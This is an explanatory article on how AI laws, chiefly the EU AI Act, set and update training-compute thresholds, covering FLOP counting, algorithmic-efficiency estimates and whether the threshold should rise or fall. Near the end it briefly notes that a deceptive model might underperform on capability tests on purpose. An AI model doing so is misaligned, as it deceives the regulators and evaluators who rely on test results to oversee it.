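# How the compute thresholds in AI law are updated: delegated powers and expert advice

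## What is a compute threshold, and why would a law need to change it?

A compute threshold is an amount of computation that a law uses to identify the most capable AI models. A company that uses more than this amount to train a model has duties that makers of smaller models do not. The best-known example is in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, published in July 2024. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model (one able to do a wide range of distinct tasks) counts as having "high impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, unless its maker shows otherwise.

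A compute threshold is a proxy for a model's capabilities and the harm that might follow, which are what legislators care about. They chose computation because a company can calculate it early and easily. But developers keep finding ways to train better models with less computation, so a threshold that picks out the right models one year picks out the wrong ones a few years later and needs updating.

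### How to count the operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about 53,000 such chips to reach 10^25 operations in a week, and more in practice because chips run well below their rated speed during training.

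There is a standard shortcut for language models. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to correct the error, which costs about four more. That gives

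training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

or a little over three and a half times the European line. These are roughly the dimensions of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the shortcut against that model. It gave 3.8 × 10^25, while a detailed calculation that allowed for the length of the training texts gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%. The shortcut does need care with "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token. There only the active parameters count.

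The other method estimates compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, and language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of the peak. At 40%, those chips would need about 64 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is within the two to four months that large runs usually take. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulators because it discloses less about a model's design, and they propose that companies report both figures to reveal any mismatch.

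Deciding which computation to count is harder than adding it up. The AI Act refers to "cumulative" computation, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interpret this broadly. Providers must count fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run ("pre-training"), and the generation of any private synthetic data, including samples they later discarded. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and, when they train a model on another model's outputs ("distillation"), the computation used to train that other model. The exclusion for distillation looks like the widest gap, since a small model can acquire much of a large one's ability while its own count stays low.

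Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. They wrote that research on how performance grows with compute deals with pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, though the figure was about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a big model. Their argument is somewhat weaker now, because Erben and colleagues put post-training at roughly 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025.

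None of this yields an exact figure. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, so a company could report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith after using slightly more than 10^25. That matters only for models close to the threshold. Outsiders' estimates have much larger errors. In a survey covering models up to mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, listed 33 public models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that were too uncertain to place above or below it. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch AI often inferred the compute from benchmark scores. On models with known compute, that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

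### Why regulators chose compute

Timing is probably the strongest reason to base the threshold on compute. A large training run ties up thousands of chips, so the company has to budget the computation in advance, and a law can impose duties before the model exists. Regulators can't test a model's capabilities until it is trained, or count its users until it is released.

Compute is also hard to fake without paying for it. Using the same methods, a developer that trains with less gets a weaker model, whereas it could make a model do badly on a particular benchmark and keep the underlying ability. And outsiders can check the figure, at least in principle: the company that rents out the chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model's design or data. (Epoch AI's error margins show how far this depends on access to such records.)

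Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. These figures assume what they call an optimistic price and exclude staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at that level mostly spares universities and small firms, but this protection weakens over time because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

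The most disputed reason is that compute tracks capability. The evidence comes from scaling laws, the observation that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text. Smaller errors tend to go with better results on practical tasks, and more capable models can do more damage when they are misused or fail. Each of these steps holds only loosely, and Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Erben and colleagues add that compute predicts average performance across many tasks much better than performance on any one task. This matters for a law about danger because the concern is often one particular skill, such as breaking into computer networks.

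### An initial filter

Because compute is a crude measure, Heim and Koessler propose using the threshold only as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses it must notify the regulator and test the model for dangerous abilities. The test results, not the compute figure, then determine which safeguards the model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the model from theft, can apply as soon as the model crosses the threshold, provided that the company may drop them if testing shows they are unnecessary. The general principle is that a rough measure should trigger light, reversible duties, while burdensome or permanent ones should wait for a better measure.

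Other fields of law also use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, although smaller platforms can also cause harm.

Because the threshold is used as a filter, it also doesn't need to be as precise. If it is too low, companies and officials waste effort on harmless models, and if it is too high, a dangerous model may escape examination. The second error is worse, but the AI Act partly remedies it by letting the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

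In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 floating-point operations in training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must also test the model (including by simulated attack), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware that holds it. The provider can argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones, but these duties still apply while the Commission considers the argument. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

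The duties to reduce risks and secure the model go beyond what a pure filter would require. Heim and Koessler think the Act can still work as a filter if the codes of practice that spell out its duties match the safeguards to test results. The threshold would still determine which companies must begin this work, and an outdated threshold picks out the wrong ones.

### Three ways to keep the number current

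A fixed threshold covers more models each year, partly because training runs use more compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used to train notable models grows about fourfold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold once would help for only a few years. The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is about 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Better training methods also let models below the threshold reach abilities that once required 10^25 FLOP.

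The most direct remedy is for the legislature to amend the law, as the EU has done with the AI Act. On 29 May 2026 the Council and the Parliament adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The National Law Review notes that the amendment left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable. The Omnibus was adopted almost two years after the Act was published. If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they become about thirteen times larger in that time, which is more than the tenfold gap between 10^25 and 10^26.

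A legislature can instead let another body change the threshold. The AI Act gives the Commission power to do this by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of an EU law and takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Officials with technical staff and outside advisers can then update one figure without reopening the rest of the law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission preferred to keep the update separate from its wider reform of digital rules. Even with this power, the Commission had not committed to an update by April 2026, although experts and EU governments had urged one, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

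The remaining option is to write a formula into the law that updates the threshold automatically. Heim and Koessler's example is a threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run to date. This is the fastest method because it needs no decision, but the threshold can jump suddenly. On Epoch AI's estimates, the largest known run at the start of 2025 was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Under a one-tenth rule, that one release would have raised the threshold from 5 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25, and the 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would have gone from well above the threshold to below it.

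The main objection on grounds of legal certainty is that the threshold can jump in this way. Companies plan training runs in advance and take months to complete them, so a change in the meantime can alter their duties after they have spent the money. Legislatures amend laws slowly, but their public debates give companies long notice. A delegated authority falls somewhere in between, and it can make its changes more predictable. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators publish the range in which they expect future thresholds to fall, and perhaps observe a minimum period between changes.

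Accountability is another reason for the legislature to set the threshold. Setting it is a political choice, because it determines which firms bear the costs of regulation and how much risk the public accepts. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Voters can hold legislators to account for such a choice more easily than they can an official or an adviser, though Parliament and Council keep some control over the Commission through their right to object. If the law uses a formula, elected politicians choose the formula, but the resulting threshold depends partly on what the leading developers disclose. Erben and colleagues warn that a developer could time or shape its disclosures to shift the threshold.

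A law can combine these methods. Heim and Koessler would let a regulator override an automatic threshold, because a formula tied to the largest training run does not reflect new evidence about which models are dangerous.

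## How fast do better training methods erode a fixed threshold?

How often a regulator has to update a compute threshold depends largely on how quickly developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance, so a method that is twice as efficient needs half as many operations. Efficiency can improve through better model design, training procedures or training text, and most estimates combine all three.

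Suppose that efficiency improves by a factor g each year. A capability that took T0 operations when legislators set the threshold then takes

T(t) = T0 / g^t

operations t years later. With T0 = 10^25 and g = 3, after three years that is

10^25 / 3^3 = 10^25 / 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

A developer could then match the models that legislators had in mind with a twenty-seventh of the computation, and stay well under the threshold.

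Current estimates of g run from 1.57 to about 60. After three years, the same capability would take 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP at the low end and 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP at the high end. The high-end result is hard to believe, because a single A100 chip could perform that much computation in under two days at its rated speed. If a rate of 60 is right at all, it probably holds only for short periods.

By the same formula, a capability needs only a tenth of its original compute after log 10 / log g years, which is about five years at g = 1.57, two years at g = 3 and seven months at g = 60. Reviewing the threshold every two years would therefore be soon enough at g = 1.57 but far too late at g = 60.

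Researchers often express the same gain as effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. At g = 3, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2027 has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP relative to 2024, so it should perform about as well as a 2024 model trained with 27 times as many operations. The AI Act counts only the operations actually performed, so the 2027 model and a 2024 model trained with 10^25 FLOP are both exactly at its threshold.

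### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate is a historical one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with their sizes, training data and errors in predicting standard test texts. They then fitted a scaling law in which each year of progress acts as if it had added parameters and data:

error = A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β

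Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the time in years. Better methods make each parameter more effective at rate a and each token more effective at rate b. Because compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed error halves every (ln 2) / (a + b) years.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this equation by checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a g of about 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3), which later writers usually round to 3.

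There are good reasons to distrust the estimate's precision. Developers adopted new methods and larger training runs at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The trend also implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, and Ho and colleagues note that they never observed a gain that large in their data. Using updated data, Anson Ho, the first author, later gave a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Ho also conceded that the model wrongly treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, had argued that because of this error, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

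Text-prediction error is also a dated measure, and newer benchmarks tend to become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. It first measures how much capability rises with compute within families of models that share a training recipe, then how much the best models have improved beyond what their compute would predict. Its central estimate is a g of 6.

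That figure depends heavily on the first step, for which Ho and colleagues had only three model families, all made by Meta. The Llama 2 family gives a g of 4 and the Llama 3.1 family gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 was so different.

The highest current figure comes from Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a score falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines gives a fall of about 60-fold a year.

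The individual lines range from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year, and some are based on only two models. A commenter on the post argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a median of 16, about the same as before, and an average of 44, which was somewhat lower. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

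Scher distinguishes "catch-up" progress, or how fast others can repeat an existing capability with less compute, from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the kind that erodes a fixed threshold, and it can be faster than frontier progress, partly because of distillation.

### Why the estimates disagree

The most serious disagreement is about whether g is a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested historical improvements experimentally instead of inferring them from published models. They trained small language models, swapped one component at a time, and measured how much more compute the older version needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes made training 7.9 times more efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual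 gains. Even with other researchers' estimates for the untested improvements included, the total was under 100 times, far below 22,000.

They then trained models of different sizes and found that one change mattered more as compute grew. This was the move from the LSTM, a design common before 2017, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. At a modest level of performance, the Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient, and at a higher level it was 29 times more efficient. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, and broke down the gain since 2012 as follows:

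- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer
- 3.7-fold from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text
- 2.6-fold from everything else they counted

That makes about 3,360-fold in total, or 2.1-fold a year.

If this is right, a high threshold erodes faster than a low one, and the simple drift formula is only an approximation. The measured rate also depends on which older method researchers use as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern Transformers seems to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold advantage when compared with a plainer Transformer. Developers had switched to Transformers long before the EU set its threshold, so a rate that comes mostly from that switch is a poor guide to how fast the threshold will erode from here.

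*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) presents an extreme version of this idea in a simple model. Capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, so in the model a training run of 10^25 FLOP would eventually stop benefiting from new methods, and the threshold would stop eroding. The paper also suggests a less reassuring reading of the experiments, that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were doing large runs. If compute became scarce, they might look for methods that suit small ones.

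The evidence for dependence on scale is thin. Gundlach and colleagues' largest models had 29 million parameters, and they extended their trend to draw conclusions about training runs many thousands of times larger than those it covers. They also did not examine methods introduced after 2023.

Data quality is another source of disagreement. Ho and colleagues could not tell in 2024 whether developers had found better text or better ways to learn from it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two by pairing each year's public training recipe with each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and training models on every pair. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was smaller than the product of the two. It works out to 1.57-fold a year, which is the low figure in the calculation above.

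This estimate is probably too low for models near the threshold. Patel and Han note that their runs were too small to benefit from improvements that help only at larger scale, and they left out synthetic data and new ways of splitting text into tokens. But they suspect that careful data filtering helps small models more than large ones, so some of the gain they found may not carry over to large models.

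The estimated rate also depends on the benchmark. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models and estimated that methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or three to four times a year. They measured this on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On a test of hard mathematics problems, they estimated an 11-fold gain. A threshold meant to track one dangerous skill could therefore erode faster or more slowly than the average suggests.

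Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in efficiency between developers. Some were up to 61 times more efficient than small developers, and even within one company efficiency varied about 41-fold between models. An industry-wide g averages over these differences. A regulator might reasonably care more about the most efficient developer than the average one, since that developer is the first to reach a given capability with compute below the threshold.

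The table applies the drift formula to each estimate, starting from 10^25 FLOP.

| Estimate | Models or methods covered | g (per year) | Compute needed after three years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, small runs | 1.57 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 5.1 × 10^23 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | 3 to 4 | 1.6 to 3.7 × 10^23 |
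| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Recent models, 38 benchmarks | 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Scher | 2023–2025, catch-up | 16 to 60 | 4.6 × 10^19 to 2.4 × 10^21 |

Some figures near 3 don't independently support a g of about 3, because they are based wholly or partly on the cost of running models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives roughly 3 a year for that cost, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined that figure with three estimates for training and got about 2.5 a year. Tadepalli gave half the weight to running costs because the paper is about how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could support. A compute threshold is about training, so a regulator should not use the combined number.

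Studies of recent models are more relevant to a threshold set in 2023 or 2024 than the long historical averages are. They tend to give higher rates, but they are also noisier. A g of 3 looks like a cautious working assumption rather than a central estimate, especially since most of these studies cover only part of what developers do after the main training run.

### Gains after pre-training

Developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it, giving it tools such as a web browser, or changing how they prompt it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model was trained with compute C, and reaching the improved model's score without the improvement would have taken an estimated training compute of C′, the compute-equivalent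 gain is C′ / C.

One example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and used about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The fine-tuning therefore produced a compute-equivalent gain of at least 20 on those tests, and it used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

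Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, meaning that they raised benchmark performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold would. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These numbers come from other researchers' published results and are often specific to one kind of task. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions gave a gain above 3,900 on that task and none on many other language tests. A gain of 5 on one benchmark is therefore less valuable than five times the training compute, which would improve the model's performance generally.

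Newer evidence concerns reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that early reasoning models had a gain of roughly 10 on benchmarks of science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this improvement as being as large as the one from the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Part of the gain comes from extra computation each time the model answers, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

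Nobody has a reliable yearly rate for gains from post-training, because developers publish little about their post-training compute. Epoch AI cites an informal figure from Anthropic of a factor of 3 a year, given without reasoning. If that were right and the gains multiplied, a g of 3 before post-training would become 9 overall. Ho's best guess for all of training is close to that, a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. At a factor of 10 a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP would take 10^22 three years later.

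These gains hardly show up in the AI Act's count of training compute. Fine-tuning counts, but it barely raises the total, even if it improves the model as much as five times the training compute would have. A new prompting method adds nothing. Outsiders can also make such improvements after a model's release, when the regulator may already have decided how to treat it. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", with precautions beginning at a capability level somewhat below the one that testing shows to be dangerous.

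### More developers reach a capability, and the leaders move ahead

Better training methods help both small and large developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects. Through the access effect, a given level of performance takes less investment over time, so more developers can reach it. Through the performance effect, a given investment buys better performance, so those who already spend the most can improve further. Pilz, Heim and Brown adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of training data.

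Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers whose budgets stay constant: a leading company, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As training methods improve, the leading company becomes able to do so, then the mid-sized company and finally the individual. By then the leading company's models are far beyond X. If X is dangerous, the leading company will probably encounter it first, and for a limited period only a few developers will have it.

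Their argument is about the dollar cost of training, which falls with cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. Together, these cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Only better algorithms erode a threshold set in FLOP, because cheaper chips don't change how many operations a capability takes.

In practice, the leaders' budgets have also grown, with the compute behind the largest models increasing about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If g is 3, the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Over three years, the compute needed for a capability that once took 10^25 FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10^23, while a leader that started at 10^25 would be using 1.25 × 10^27. The threshold would then miss new models with the old capability and cover models far behind the leaders,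 which is why people disagree about whether to lower it or raise it.

Mertens and colleagues found both effects in recent data. Among the best models, greater compute explained 80% to 90% of performance, and scaling alone could account for the whole improvement from the top model in their first period to the top model in their last. At lower levels of performance, efficiency contributed much more. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over roughly two years.

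How quickly access to a capability spreads also depends on what developers share. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies have become reluctant to publish their methods, which slows others down, but that a company can give others a capability at once by releasing a model's parameters. Smaller developers also catch up where performance has a ceiling, because the leaders gain little from further progress once they reach it. Performance on recognising handwritten digits reached its ceiling in the early 2000s.

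Erosion eventually limits what any threshold can do. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a case where a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Regulators could set a threshold low enough to cover that training run, but they would have no practical way to find whoever was running it.

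## Should the threshold go up or down?

The right direction depends on what a regulator wants the threshold to keep constant. If the aim is to cover every model with a given level of capability, the number has to follow the drift formula down, by the factor g each year. Another aim is to cover whichever models are the most advanced at the time, often called the frontier. New models benefit from broadly the same improvements in method, so g roughly cancels out when a regulator compares them with each other. The number then has to rise as fast as the largest training runs grow. If those runs grow by a factor f each year, a threshold that starts at T0 should after t years be

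T0 / g^t to hold capability constant, or

T0 × f^t to keep up with the frontier.

Epoch AI also estimates f at about 5, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. With f = 5 and g = 3, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 1.1 × 10^24 within two years to hold capability constant, or rise to 2.5 × 10^26 to keep up with the frontier. Even with better measurements of g, a regulator would still have to choose between these two goals.

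Erben and colleagues treat whether the threshold should go up or down as an open question for the Commission. A regulator that wants early warning of new abilities mainly needs to see the newest and largest models, whereas one that wants to control a dangerous ability needs to see every model that has it. Erben and colleagues favour early warning and would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

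### Above, at or below the frontier

In 2024, Heim and Koessler put the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 operations. A threshold above the frontier covers only models larger than any yet built. These are the most important models to examine, because nobody has been able to observe what they can do. There are also few of them. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, took this approach with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The drawback is that an existing model, which falls below the threshold, may turn out to be dangerous.

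A threshold at the frontier, such as the EU's, also covers the best existing models. In 2024 some of these arguably showed early signs of dangerous abilities. Some developers had reported that their models were not dangerous, and a government might want to check those reports. A threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25, adds a margin of safety but means more work on models that prove harmless.

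These positions are relative to the largest training runs, so a fixed threshold moves from one position to the next as runs grow. In 2024 the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was a fifth of the largest known training run. The largest known run is now xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold. On Heim and Koessler's scale, 10^25 is now below the frontier, the most cautious of their positions, although nobody decided to make the law more cautious. A threshold of 10^26 would now be a fifth of the largest known run, as 10^25 was in 2024.

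The comparison depends on what companies disclose. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026, but Grok-3 was already almost as large in February 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run should have become about thirteen times larger over those 19 months. Either companies have stopped disclosing their largest runs or growth has slowed, and the public figures don't show which.

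The largest model is also not always the most advanced. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer, says that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessments did not show it to be markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. The article suggests that other companies had better algorithms. A regulator that sets its threshold by the largest training run could therefore miss smaller models of equal ability.

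### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's latest list, from mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP. Only two of them, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26. The estimate for Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but the likely range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may be below 10^26. Grok 4 is a third model above 10^26. The list omits later releases and does not count fine-tuned versions separately, so the current totals are almost certainly higher.

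Only projections are available for more recent dates. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a median of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25.

Nine of the 33 models have compute estimates below 2 × 10^25, so doubling the threshold would remove more than a quarter of the list. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI describes nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative, and it gives no figure for eight of the speculative ones. In its wider database, Epoch AI uses "speculative" for values that could be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction.

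Lowering the threshold would add far more models than raising it would remove. As of May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, about ten times the number above 10^25.

### Setting the number by what a regulator can examine

These counts matter because regulators have limited staff. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold should produce a manageable number of assessments, and they ask how many models the Commission can realistically examine in depth. This question has become more practical now that the Commission can evaluate models itself and restrict their market access, as Stan reported.

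A fixed threshold makes a regulator's workload very hard to predict. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number of models above 10^25, for dates up to August 2026, ranged from 25 to 2,007. A threshold tied to the largest run would cover a steadier number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would cover a median of 14 to 16 models in the coming years, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That is close to the 10 to 20 models Erben and colleagues want covered, so a regulator short of staff and one that wants to follow the frontier would both raise the threshold.

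A regulator's capacity is a weak basis for a safety rule on its own, though. A model is no less dangerous because the regulator lacks the resources to test it, and a government can hire more people. The number of models the staff can handle also depends on how thorough each assessment is. A regulator might examine a few new models closely and only check the paperwork for the rest.

### The same progress supports both directions

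Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they add that better algorithms also bring capable models within reach of start-ups and university groups. The law would then burden many organisations with few resources, and the regulator would have to supervise them all, which is a reason to raise the threshold.

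The burden on small developers is mainly a reason not to lower the threshold, and only a modest reason to raise it. A better algorithm does not make 10^25 operations cheaper, so it does not by itself push a small company over a fixed threshold. It may do so indirectly, because a run of that size now produces a better model and more companies find it worth the money. The burden is clearer if the regulator lowers the threshold to follow capability. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $7 million for 10^25 operations, a run of 10^24 costs about $700,000, which many more organisations can afford.

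Cheaper hardware more directly affects who crosses the threshold. A training run that cost $7 million in 2024 costs about half that in 2026, so more companies can afford one, although cheaper chips alone do not make the model more capable. Heim and Koessler accept that this could justify raising the threshold to limit the burden on companies and officials, but they warn that doing so means accepting more risk to society.

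### Holding risk constant

A threshold could track capability perfectly and still not track danger. A model that is good at breaking into computers does less harm if defenders have already used similar models to find and fix security flaws. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to consider how well society can defend itself, how many people want to misuse AI, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders.

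To extend the drift formula to cover better defences, suppose they let society tolerate models with s times more effective compute each year at the same level of risk. The threshold that holds risk constant then changes by a factor of s / g each year. If g is 3, the threshold should fall when s is below 3, stay the same when s is 3, and rise when s is above 3. None of the studies of algorithmic progress measures anything like s, and s probably differs between threats such as hacking and biological weapons.

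Heim and Koessler conclude that algorithmic progress sets an upper limit on how fast a regulator might need to lower the threshold. This is true only if defences at least hold steady. Heim and Koessler also consider it possible that malicious actors will become more numerous or more capable. In that case, s could be below 1 and the threshold would have to fall faster than g alone implies.

Better knowledge of which models are dangerous is another reason for change, and Heim and Koessler put it first. Regulators chose current thresholds as a precaution, because models above them might be dangerous. If tests keep finding that these models are not dangerous, the regulator can raise the threshold and concentrate on larger ones. Erben and colleagues likewise suggest treating consistently low-risk results as a sign that the threshold is too low.

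Heim and Koessler note that it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability, since small changes in a prompt can produce very different answers. A company could also make its model underperform on purpose, and a deceptive model might do so on its own. Several reassuring tests are therefore weaker evidence for raising the threshold than one alarming result is for keeping it.

### What does "most advanced" mean in the AI Act?

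Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models, but it does not specify as of when. If it means the most advanced models at any given time, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it means those of 2024, when the Act became law, the threshold should fall as training methods improve.

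Heim and Koessler think the standard changes over time. They argue that legislators who wanted a fixed standard would have named a date for legal certainty. The Act's preamble supports this. *Recital 111*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, describes an "initial threshold" that should be "adjusted over time". It also describes compute as a relevant approximation of capability according to the state of the art "at the time of entry into force". The drafters could evidently have tied the definition to a date too, but they did not. Under Article 51(3), the provision on updates, the thresholds should also "reflect the state of the art".

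The best argument for a fixed standard comes from the Act's purpose. The recital attributes systemic risk to "particularly high capabilities" and calls for thresholds that are strong predictors of that risk. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2024 can still do so after better models appear, but under a moving standard it would eventually stop counting as having high-impact capabilities. The Commission's power to designate individual models might not solve this, because a designated model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high-impact ones, so the bar for designation would move with the definition.

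The Commission could cite the Act's stated reasons for an update to support a change in either direction. Article 51(3) mentions "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". If the aim is constant capability, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the threshold, but hardware efficiency is not, and Heim and Koessler suspect that the legislators misunderstood this. Hardware efficiency is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to move with the frontier, since better hardware is part of why the frontier rises. Erben and colleagues attribute the growth in training compute since 2018 in roughly equal parts to better chips, more chips and longer runs.

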